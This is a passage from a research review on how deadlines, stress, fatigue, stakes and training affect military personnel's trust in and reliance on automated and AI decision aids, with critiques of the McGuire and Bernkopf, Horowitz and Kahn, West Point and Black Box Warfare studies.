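There is some evidence that a deadline on a single decision has a similar effect to Daly's heavier workload, which gave people more to do in the available time. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (McGuire and Bernkopf, 2023) reports that Rice and Keller found in 2009 that time pressure increased overall reliance on automation. The paper's explanation is that people in a hurry rely more on intuition.

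*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article by a Stanford student, describes a recent study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Participants followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong, and they felt more confident in their answers even after it had misled them. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a faulty AI.

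Tripling the odds that people follow the AI raises the share who follow it by a factor of less than three. If three-quarters of people followed it without a limit, the odds were three to one. Tripling them gives nine to one, or 90 percent. That is still a serious increase, because the share who resisted would fall from 25 percent to 10 percent.

These figures cover only wrong answers. A deadline should also make people accept more right answers, so an assistant that is wrong once in 20 answers could still improve the results of people who have no time to think. Thirty seconds may be plenty for a duty officer watching live video, but it is far too short for an analyst who needs another satellite photograph.

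### Stress without a deadline

A deadline may increase reliance by making people anxious or by leaving them too little time to think. McGuire and Bernkopf tried to separate these two effects by stressing people without limiting their time. They recruited 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, 75 of them on active duty. Half went through a standard 15-minute stress procedure that makes people feel judged and unable to control what is happening, and the others went through a harmless version. The stressed group's anxiety scores rose by almost ten points, and their saliva contained more of the stress hormone cortisol.

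Participants then tried 100 times to work out the pattern in a sequence of ones, twos and threes and choose the next number. Each time, after the participant answered, one of two AI partners gave its own answer, and the participant could switch to it. One partner was right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, but the researchers told participants that both were right about 90 percent of the time. Everyone earned 40 cents for each correct answer, up to about $50, but only half of them knew this during the task.

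McGuire and Bernkopf expected stress to increase reliance without affecting trust. Instead, stressed participants rated both partners, including the poor one, as more trustworthy, but their switch rate did not differ significantly overall. Participants in general relied more on the better partner, so they had learned from experience that it was better.

Stress may also have affected how well people distinguished the two partners. McGuire and Bernkopf analyzed the 63 men separately because there were too few women to compare. Among men who did not know about the money, those under stress relied less on the good partner than unstressed men did. Stressed men's switch rates for the two partners differed by 10 percentage points if they did not know about the money and by 27 points if they did. This suggests that stress makes people less discerning unless they have a reason to pay attention. But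 each of the four groups contained only about 16 men, and the whole sample did not show the same pattern, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

McGuire and Bernkopf are wrong to compare the switch rates with each partner's reliability, as if people should switch 90 percent of the time for the good partner and 60 percent for the poor one. Participants' first answers differed from their partner's in 56 percent of trials, which suggests that they were right only about half the time. If their errors were unrelated to the partner's, even the poor partner was more likely than they were to be right when the two disagreed. Unless they could tell which of their own answers were good, they would have earned the most by switching every time. Stressed men who relied less on the good partner were therefore probably underrelying on it, and so were those who relied on the poor partner a little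 over half the time.

In the same experiment, participants generally took longer to reject a partner's answer than to accept it, and the slowest decisions came from stressed participants who knew about the money and were rejecting the good partner. If rejecting advice takes more thought, people who are short of time should do it less often. But these decisions took only about a second, so the delay is too small to explain the effect of the 30-second limit in the Wharton study. People in that study may have lacked time to work out their own answers.

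### A night without sleep

Naval operators search sonar images of the seabed for possible threats, often after a long day at sea collecting the images. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied how fatigue affects these operators' trust in software. They analysed results from 36 active-duty personnel trained in this work, who stayed awake for more than 24 hours without caffeine. The participants searched simulated images at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day.

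In three of the four sessions, software drew a dashed circle around anything that looked like the main type of target, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates similar to those of systems in service, and its accuracy stayed the same throughout.

| | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
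| Trust in the software (1–7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Correct circles rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Wrong circles accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |

Trust fell, but participants did not reject more of the software's correct circles. The statistical test favoured neither a change nor no change in how often they rejected wrong circles. Each set of images contained only five targets of the main type, so the figures for correct circles are based on at most five decisions per person in each session.

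Smith and colleagues attribute the fall in trust mainly to fatigue. They argue that repeated use was not the cause because participants' ratings of their familiarity with the software did not change. This argument is weak because people can see many more of a tool's mistakes without feeling more familiar with it. The sessions after midnight always came last, so tiredness and experience increased together. Researchers could separate the two by having rested participants complete the same number of sessions over several days.

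Fatigue may do more harm to people's judgement of their own work. Participants found about 79 percent of the targets when rested and 78 percent the next morning, but their confidence in their false detections rose from 2.11 to 2.46 out of 5. Their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same, so confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to inspect or destroy an object. The higher confidence could also affect reliance, since people in the drone task who were surer of their first answers were less likely to accept the robot's correction. However, the order of the sessions complicates this finding about fatigue as well.

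Participants also had little reason to rely on the software, because when rested they found about 79 percent of the targets with or without the circles. Fatigue might have affected reliance more if the software had helped more, because tired people would then have had more to gain by following it.

### How far money and staged danger can stand for combat

Experiments can use money to represent one feature of combat, that mistakes have consequences. In McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment, knowing about a payment of 40 cents per answer may have helped stressed men tell a good adviser from a poor one. Larger stakes might therefore improve people's judgement of a system without changing how much they rely on it overall, an effect that an experiment would miss if it recorded only average reliance.

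But participants lose the same 40 cents whichever error they make, while missing an attacker and shooting a civilian are very different mistakes. Researchers could make the penalties unequal, for instance by fining people 30 times as much for a missed attacker as for a false alarm. They could then calculate which flags a participant should follow and check whether people follow them. This would test whether people respond sensibly to unequal penalties, but not how they respond to fear or to the prospect of killing someone.

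McGuire and Bernkopf rewarded right answers but did not fine people for wrong ones, because losing money might have caused additional stress. A researcher who finds that fines change reliance would therefore also need to measure stress to tell whether people were responding to the possible loss or to the stress it caused.

The stress in their experiment, unlike fear in combat, was unrelated to the task. Participants became anxious because other people had judged them, and choosing the right number could not change that. An air-defence crew fears the missile on its screen, and the fear may pass once the crew has dealt with it. This fear could draw more attention to the system's output, whereas worry about an earlier humiliation might take attention away from it.

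A staged emergency, such as a mock fire, could come closer to operational threat. People who believe a building is burning have a reason to care whether a machine's directions are right, and their fear is about the decision they have to make. But they will believe it for only a few minutes, and the deception works only once. They also believe that choosing the wrong exit would endanger mainly themselves, whereas an officer who accepts a wrong classification may kill someone else. And they would not have had weeks to learn how the machine behaves, as a command post crew would.

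Laboratory substitutes for combat conditions are more useful for finding the direction of an effect than its size. The effect of deadlines should carry over to combat fairly well, because people who have no time to check advice cannot check it in either setting. The finding that stress did not change reliance is much less likely to carry over, because fifteen minutes of being judged may be too mild to show how expecting to die affects reliance.

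### Stakes and strain compared

One might expect higher stakes to make people cautious about a machine and strain to make them dependent on it. The experiments only partly support this:

| What changed | Study and participants | Trust in the machine | Reliance on the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of a convoy mission | Lyons and Stokes, 40 people | Not measured | Rose |
| Perceived risk of a convoy mission (measured, not varied) | Pearson and colleagues, 126 students | No difference | — |
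| Risk of working with an autonomous teammate | Satterfield, two experiments | Mixed | — |
| Risk label on a robot's profile | Yagoda, 329 people online | Set by the researcher | Stated willingness fell slightly |
| Warning of an enemy attack on the system | Daly, 40 officers and cadets | Fell | Fell |
| Workload | Daly, the same 40 | No change | Rose after a warning, otherwise no change |
| Time pressure | Rice and Keller | — | Rose |
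| 30-second limit | Wharton study, described by Gupta | — | Rose for wrong answers |
| Stress | McGuire and Bernkopf, 80 people, mostly serving personnel | Rose | No overall change |
| Knowing about a payment for right answers | McGuire and Bernkopf, the same 80 | Rose for the good partner only | No overall change |
| Time awake | Smith and colleagues, 36 serving personnel | Fell | No clear change |

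Higher stakes had no consistent effect. People relied more on the automated tool in the riskier convoy missions, but were slightly less willing to use a robot with a high-risk label. The convoy leader had to follow an adviser or guess, while Yagoda's participants could decline to use the robot, and this difference may matter more than the level of risk. Higher stakes can make people refuse the machine when refusing is safe, but when every option is dangerous, they may choose whichever adviser seems better informed.

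Deadlines and heavy workloads, which leave people short of time, increased reliance in at least some conditions, whereas stress and lack of sleep had no clear effect on it. Trust ratings, by contrast, rose with stress, did not change with workload and fell over a night without sleep. A commander therefore could not use any one of these ratings to predict how much a tired, anxious and overworked crew would rely on its software.

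Only McGuire and Bernkopf varied both stakes and strain, by combining stress with knowledge of the payment. Neither changed reliance significantly in the whole sample. Among the men, stress reduced reliance on the good partner if they did not know about the money, and knowing about it increased reliance on that partner if they were under stress. If that result is replicated, stakes and strain can have opposing effects, but in the reverse of the expected directions. Two parts of operational threat also had opposing effects in Daly's experiment, where suspicion of the enemy reduced use of the system and workload increased it. In war the two are likely to occur together, because an enemy that has tampered with a defender's software has good reason to launch a large raid at the same time. The officers in Daly's simulator who faced both conditions had the lowest trust of any group but still accepted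 most of the system's recommendations.

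## Survey experiments on identifying and striking targets

Daly had only ten people in each group, and most laboratory experiments on reliance are similarly small. Survey experiments can avoid this problem because a questionnaire can present the same decision to thousands of people at little cost. Two studies with overlapping authors asked people to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. A third asked Israeli military personnel whether to approve strikes. The targets in all three were imaginary, and no participant was in danger.

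### Nine thousand people identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. They argue that members of the public are suitable participants because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they see no reason to think civilians would do it differently.

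Participants learned which features, such as the shape of the tail, distinguished their own country's aircraft from an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and got feedback after each answer. Then they identified ten more, each partly hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In about eight rounds out of nine, an adviser then offered its own identification, and the participant could keep or change the answer. In the other rounds, the first answer was final. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants read that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained.

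People changed 23 percent of the answers on which they received advice. The switch rate, as defined earlier, would be higher, because the 23 percent includes rounds in which the adviser agreed. The advice contradicted about half of all first answers, since there were only two possible answers and the researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right. If people changed their answers only when contradicted, they switched in about 46 percent of disagreements, compared with 58 to 67 percent in the drone task with the robot.

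Horowitz and Kahn found no general preference for or against algorithms. People followed a human adviser more often than an algorithm when both were described as well tested, but followed the algorithm more often when both were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who is still learning. Describing an adviser as extensively tested increased switching by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. This description had little effect on people whose general trust in AI was below the median and more on those above it, so test results may be least persuasive to the people who most doubt the technology.

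Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice, even if the advice is no better than a guess. People who got every practice aircraft right changed 18 percent of their answers after advice from the algorithm, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. That difference is reasonable, since people who can do the task need less help.

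People also changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Time pressure may have contributed, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came second.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how experience with AI affects people's reliance on it. They expected people with no knowledge of AI to be wary of it, those with a little to rely on it too much, and those with a lot to be more balanced. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

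They measured familiarity with AI (for example, from the news), factual knowledge of it, and experience of using it or of programming. They then combined these in an index from 0 to 1 and estimated how often people at each level would change an answer after advice from the algorithm:

| | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
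| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four rows show the expected rise and fall, but the right-hand side of the curve is less certain than it looks in the table. The estimates come from a formula with a squared term, which can only produce a single smooth hump or dip. According to the published coefficients, switching falls to 16 percent only at an index of 1, but nobody in the survey scored above 0.86, where the formula gives about 19 percent. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the estimated fall depends on a small minority.

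It is also unclear where the peak is, because the formula puts it at an index of about 0.42 while the simple averages peak near 0.2. The survey is therefore better evidence that reliance rises and then falls with experience than of the level of experience at which it starts to fall.

Horowitz and Kahn also have more direct evidence of overreliance than a high rate of switching, which does not establish it by itself. Among people with low practice scores, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background corrected a mistake and half introduced one. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70 percent of changes were corrections. This suggests that they were better at telling good advice from bad, although probably few people had both a low practice score and a very high AI background.

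If the curve also holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could increase overreliance before longer training reduces it. But the survey compared people who already had different levels of experience, and they may have differed in other ways too.

### West Point cadets do the same task

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

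They tested three hypotheses. The first was that cadets would show more automation bias than the public, because armies value speed and few officers know enough about AI to recognise its risks. The second was that cadets would show less of it, because West Point teaches all of them about military technology and they expect to depend on it in combat. The third was that cadets would show less algorithm aversion regardless of which of the first two was right, because their training emphasises the use of decision-support systems.

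| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after advice (descriptive tables) | 23% | 14% |
| Answers changed after advice (main comparison) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed after advice from an algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed after advice from a human | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Changed when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
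| Changed when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Rounds counted as automation bias | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for changed answers and does not explain the difference between them. In both, the cadets changed their answers roughly 60 percent as often as the public.

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the algorithm's advice. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When the researchers analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the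 public 18.2 percent. This is evidence for the second hypothesis and against the first.

But following wrong advice less often is not enough to show better calibration, because a participant who ignored all advice would never follow any that was wrong. Ignoring it would even have been the best policy for a cadet who identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, since the advice was right only half the time. A system that an army fields should be right much more often, and ignoring its advice would leave many errors uncorrected. To distinguish good judgement from a habit of ignoring advice, we need to know how often cadets accepted correct advice when their own first answer was wrong.

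Kahn and colleagues write that they calculated algorithm aversion from rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but their figures seem to include rounds in which it agreed as well. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and the algorithm gave advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 524. The analysis covers nearly as many, 516.

The advice would have been right in about 258 of those rounds, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of them as algorithm aversion. Even if the cadets had been guessing, their first answer would have been wrong in only about 129. So in at least 100 of the supposed rejections, the cadet seems to have answered correctly at first, seen that the algorithm agreed, and kept the same answer. If so, the rates of 44 and 45 percent mostly result from how the researchers counted, and can't be used to test the third hypothesis, which they reject, or to support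 their other claim that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

The best evidence that cadets were well calibrated is how they responded to the description of the adviser. They changed their answers almost twice as often when it was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, but whether it was described as an algorithm or a human made no significant difference. Neither distinction significantly affected the young members of the public. Testing is a sensible basis for trust when people know nothing else about an adviser. But the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others, so the cadets were responding only to a claim about reliability. They might respond in the same way to a vendor's exaggerated claims.

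Defense One reported this as a finding about training, under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Kahn and colleagues think training is the likely explanation but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Training was not randomly assigned, and the two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were 72 percent male and answered in 2025, while the comparison group was 43 percent male, came from nine countries and answered in 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap does not matter, because identifying aircraft does not require knowledge of technology. Yet they also attribute some of the cadets' greater AI background to the spread of AI tools during those years.

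The cadet study's own analysis gives little reason to credit the cadets' knowledge of AI, since AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets' average score on the index was 0.41, almost exactly where reliance peaks in Horowitz and Kahn's formula. The comparison is rough because the two studies weighted the parts of the index differently, but it doesn't support the claim that the cadets were further along the curve towards good calibration.

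A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups, but scores based on five aircraft are too imprecise a measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of skill's effect. The gap in practice scores also undermines the earlier argument that civilians would do this task much as military personnel do.

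All the cadets came from one introductory course in international relations, which included students of every subject because it is compulsory. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Like the public, they had seconds to make each first identification, but their mistakes had no consequences. They also had no time to get used to a reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Cadets who resisted an unfamiliar system's advice for ten rounds might therefore follow it after a month of accurate advice.

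### Israeli personnel decide whether to strike

Approving a strike, unlike identifying an aircraft, means accepting responsibility for what follows. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied strike approval in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). They built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

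The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which describes the plan for the project, suggests that personnel might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient. It also suggests that they might instead prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who is accountable for its errors.

Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky calls the preference for humans "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" in the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes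 in full in *AI for Military Support*.

Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account gives the size of the gap, which could be small even if the evidence for it is strong. If participants were split evenly between the two experiments and between the two sources, and each made one decision, a gap of six or seven percentage points would be statistically significant. A gap of that size might change a few strikes in a hundred, while a gap of 30 points would change how a headquarters works.

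### A preference is not necessarily a mistake

Participants treated the same kind of information differently depending on whether it came from the system or from analysts, but the comparison doesn't show that they were wrong to do so. Their preference counts as algorithm aversion only if the system was at least as good as the analysts, and participants had to judge that for themselves. An officer who has seen such a system mislabel people has a reason to doubt the next label, even if the questionnaire presents it in the same words as a colleague's report.

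The larger gap at high collateral damage does not necessarily mean that people become more averse to machines as the stakes rise. A small, constant difference in belief could produce the same result. Suppose an officer thinks a target is 95 percent likely to be genuine if a human analyst identified it, and 88 percent likely if the system did. The strike will harm the civilians nearby whether or not the target is genuine, but it brings a military benefit only if it is. In a much simplified calculation, the officer should approve it if

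*p* × B > H, or *p* > H / B

where *p* is the probability that the target is genuine, B is the benefit of striking a genuine target and H is the expected harm to civilians, measured on the same scale.

| Civilian harm (H) as a share of the benefit (B) | Human analyst's target (95%) | System's target (88%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Approve | Approve |
| 90% | Approve | Reject |
| 97% | Reject | Reject |

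The officer's opinion of the system is the same in every row, but it affects the decision only in the second row. Real officers do not put civilian deaths and military benefit on a common scale, and the law gives them no formula for doing so. But anyone who demands more certainty when more civilians are at risk will behave in roughly this way. Researchers could test whether opinions of the system itself fall as civilian harm rises by asking participants how likely each target is to be genuine.

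Fear of blame could also widen the gap when collateral damage is high, if officers feel that a human analyst, unlike a machine, would share responsibility for the deaths.

The experiments do not show whether officers doubted the system in general or only when its advice would lead to killing civilians. Distinguishing the two would require a system that sometimes advises against a strike, but by Shereshevsky's description, participants only decided whether to approve strikes.

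Shereshevsky also reports that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, although many legal scholars assume that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. The result is good evidence that these participants did not give a machine more authority than a person, but it does not show that officers would check a machine's targets. If they approved 90 percent of targets from the system and 95 percent from analysts, they would prefer the analysts while hardly scrutinising either. A questionnaire with a few scenarios is also a poor test of how officers behave after hundreds of recommendations, or when they spend as little as 20 seconds on each, as disputed reports say they did in Gaza.

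A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's tables, wrote that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. If so, approval partly reflects a person's general willingness to use force. Someone who approves every strike shows no preference between the two sources but may not have considered how reliable either is.

### Why more detail closed the gap

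The explanation result appeals to designers because it suggests that a system can overcome officers' reluctance by showing its evidence. The same reader wrote that the second experiment gave participants three pieces of source data for each strike. Someone who can see the evidence for a target relies less on the reputation of whoever compiled it, so it should matter less whether that was a human or a machine. An officer who fears an inquiry could also use the data to justify the decision afterwards. Either effect would close the gap between human and machine, so the result can't be used to tell them apart.

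If the additional data appeared only in the second experiment, other differences between the two experiments could also explain a difference in results. The participants may have differed, or they may have answered at different points in the war. A stronger test would give the additional data to a randomly chosen half of the participants in a single experiment.

Closing the gap would be an improvement only if participants then approved the right strikes. According to the abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations, but comparing approval rates cannot show this. Officers might have approved more of the system's good targets, or they might have found its bad ones more convincing. In the audit of drone alerts, people who could explore explanations were more accurate overall, but they also gave up more of their correct judgements when the classifier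 was wrong.

A scenario can test calibration only if it has a correct answer. The aircraft task has one, because each aircraft belongs to one side or the other. Whether to approve a strike that will kill some civilians depends partly on how much harm a person will accept, so two careful officers can disagree without either making a factual error. Researchers could still build in a fact to check, for instance by giving some participants source data that contradicts the system's conclusion, such as a photograph taken before the target moved away. If detailed information makes officers more thoughtful, they should approve fewer strikes when the data contradicts the system and more when the evidence is sound.

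### Danger to civilians and danger to one's own side

The three studies tested different parts of operational threat, and none of them tested danger to the participant's own side:

| | Horowitz and Kahn | Kahn and colleagues | *Black Box Warfare* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | 2,015 Israeli military personnel |
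| Decision | Is the aircraft friendly? | Is the aircraft friendly? | Should the strike go ahead? |
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes | Depends partly on values |
| Part of threat varied | Time limit, together with visibility | Time limit, together with visibility | Expected harm to civilians |
| Preferred source | Human if well tested, algorithm if not | Neither | Human |

Danger to one's own side, unlike harm to civilians, is a reason to strike, and in the simplified calculation it increases the benefit of striking a genuine target. If that benefit doubles, the same civilian harm falls from 90 to 45 percent of it, and an officer with the same beliefs would approve both the system's target and the analyst's. The preference for humans might therefore shrink when soldiers are under attack, even though it grew when civilians were at risk, so the Israeli experiments don't show that high stakes in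 general make soldiers reject machines.

Reanalyzing the existing data from the aircraft experiments could provide some evidence on this. Mistaking an enemy aircraft for a friendly one endangers one's own side, while the opposite mistake could lead to shooting down a friendly pilot, but both papers treat the two errors alike. The reanalysis could test whether people follow advice that an aircraft is hostile more readily than advice that it is friendly, and whether this differs between advice from algorithms and advice from human analysts.

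In 2017, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported survey results showing that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire, according to Brookings' *Trust but verify*. Drone operators in particular disputed the finding. It does not necessarily contradict the prediction that danger to one's own side makes people more willing to use a machine, because the soldiers were choosing between two ways of getting help, as in the convoy experiments, rather than between a machine and nothing. An air strike close to friendly troops can also kill them if it goes wrong. When troops are in danger, both doing nothing and making a mistake can therefore do more harm, and an experiment would have to vary the distance between the troops and the target to separate the two effects.

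## What officers, soldiers and analysts say they would trust

The soldiers who preferred crewed aircraft when troops were under fire expressed that attitude without having to call in a real strike. Other researchers have asked senior officers, infantry soldiers and intelligence staff what they would want from a system before trusting it. Trust ratings often fail to predict use, so these answers are weak evidence of what people would do, but they can show what makes people hesitate. Senior officers' attitudes also matter because they influence which systems a force adopts and which outputs need a person's approval. For example, a colonel who distrusts a system can write rules that stop a sergeant from relying on it, even if the sergeant trusts it.

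### Officers rate imaginary systems

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate several imaginary products whose features vary at random. The respondents were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, mostly aged 36 to 55. Each read nine scenarios in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology in a large war against an enemy of similar strength, and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5.

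The scenarios independently varied nine features: the platform (ground, air or space), purpose, precision, degree of human control, civilian casualties, number of friendly soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. More and less precise systems therefore had the same mix of other features on average, and the difference between their average ratings measures the effect of precision alone. On Lushenko's 0-to-1 scale, systems with maximum precision averaged 0.70 and those with moderate precision 0.59. The difference of 0.11 is about 0.4 points on the original five-point scale.

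The other effects, converted in the same way, were:

| Feature | Change | Effect on trust (1–5 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 to the highest level | −1.2 |
| Precision | From moderate to maximum | +0.4 |
| Human control | From shared control to full autonomy | −0.4 |
| Regulation | From none to international | +0.4 |
| Purpose | From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.3 |
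| Contribution to the mission | From medium to high | +0.2 |

Neither the platform nor the other country made a clear difference to officers' trust. Some officers said they felt less confident when China had the same technology, because China might also have found ways to counter it, but this worry did not show up in the averages.

Of the features that represent stakes, harm to civilians mattered far more than whether the system had a lethal purpose. It also seems to have outweighed the protection of friendly troops, although Lushenko describes those two effects as similar in size. Ratings averaged about 3.5 across all scenarios, 3.3 for systems that saved almost no soldiers, and 2.9 for those that harmed the most civilians. One officer would accept civilian casualties only if the system "saves at least as many US soldiers". The scenarios varied how many soldiers the system saved, but not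 how much danger the respondent's own unit was in.

These ratings may not all measure trust. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But the scenarios told officers how the technology had performed, including how many civilians it had harmed. An officer could be certain that a system would perform as described and still rate it 1 because he thought nobody should use it. The large effect of civilian casualties may therefore mostly reflect moral disapproval. The effect of precision is better evidence about trust, since precision describes how often the system gets a target right.

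Officers also set conditions that an untrustworthy system could meet. One wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no accountable human. The hypothetical classifier described earlier would seem to meet that standard, even though most of its flags in the quiet sector were false.

Lushenko also wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that officers can be sceptical of working with autonomous battlefield systems. Their average ratings are more favourable than that suggests, since even fully autonomous systems scored 3.4, on the trusting side of the midpoint. He also emphasises international regulation, but systems under US regulation scored almost as high, so officers may mainly have wanted some outside oversight. Lushenko suggests that oversight could spread accountability when something goes wrong, which resembles the earlier idea that people follow an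 approved machine to share the blame.

The two publications appear to describe a single survey, because they give the same date, colleges and quotations from respondents. *AI, trust, and the war room* presents the results as evidence about strategic-level decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers read about a technology that army forces use in battle, not about advice to a president or a general staff. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests that sceptics repeat the survey with strategic scenarios. Until then, the results are evidence about attitudes to battlefield technology, and only partly about decision support, because the technology could also carry out strikes or relay communications.

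Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, providing more than 800 ratings. When Lushenko repeated a scenario, officers gave the same answer 87 percent of the time, so they were not answering carelessly. A month later he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly if the systems contributed a lot to the mission. Cadets are both younger and less experienced than war-college officers, so the comparison can't show whether their trust will fade as they gain experience.

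### Soldiers handle the machines

The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023. For this programme, an Army laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, mainly infantry, as Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe. Unlike the war-college officers, most of these soldiers used real or simulated machines:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
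| --- | --- | --- |
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with and without future robots |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Mock battles | 18 | Trained and fought with new systems over three weeks, by day and night |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used the four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
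| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone or fired the robot's weapon |

Only the mission-planning software was clearly a decision-support system. The mock battles came closest to operational threat because soldiers faced an opposing force, but the munitions were simulated.

The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones came mostly from research on civilians or on young personnel with little operational experience. It took advice from soldiers at West Point and asked respondents to compare the machine with a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier they would otherwise depend on. This comparison is useful because a soldier who gives a machine 3 out of 5 may still prefer it to an exhausted colleague. The questions covered tasks in which failure could kill someone, such as staying concealed, providing covering fire, watching a flank and avoiding fire on friendly troops.

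The questionnaire has not yet worked as intended. Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis on answers from 67 soldiers at three events. One group of items concerned whether the machine worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and another how it compared with a soldier. The last group contained positive statements about trust that pointed in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. They conclude that this version may not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

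Their paper describes methods and gives no trust scores, so it doesn't show which machines soldiers trusted. Any future scores may also be hard to interpret. The drone part of the live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to the robot managed to adjust its sights and finish a round of practice. A low rating after such a day could mean that soldiers doubted the machine's judgement, which the Army would need better software to fix, or simply that it kept breaking, which would require sturdier hardware.

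In the mock battles, 11 members of one platoon rated an armed drone before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions. Ratings from before training can reflect only reputation and general attitudes, while later changes would also reflect experience. In the virtual environment, the researchers also recorded how much soldiers relied on the weapons. If they publish these records with the ratings, they could test whether soldiers who say they trust a weapon use it more.

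### What intelligence staff accept

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to study how to present AI-derived intelligence to national security decision-makers. For the resulting report, *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed fictitious output from a classification system in a scenario about election security. The stakes in the scenario were high, but the researchers did not vary them.

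The interviewees welcomed AI for sorting large amounts of data, summarising reports, spotting trends and flagging anomalies in source reporting. They also thought it could help challenge analysts' conclusions. They were more cautious about opaque systems, and expected that an output would need support from reporting a person could interpret before anyone based a major decision on it.

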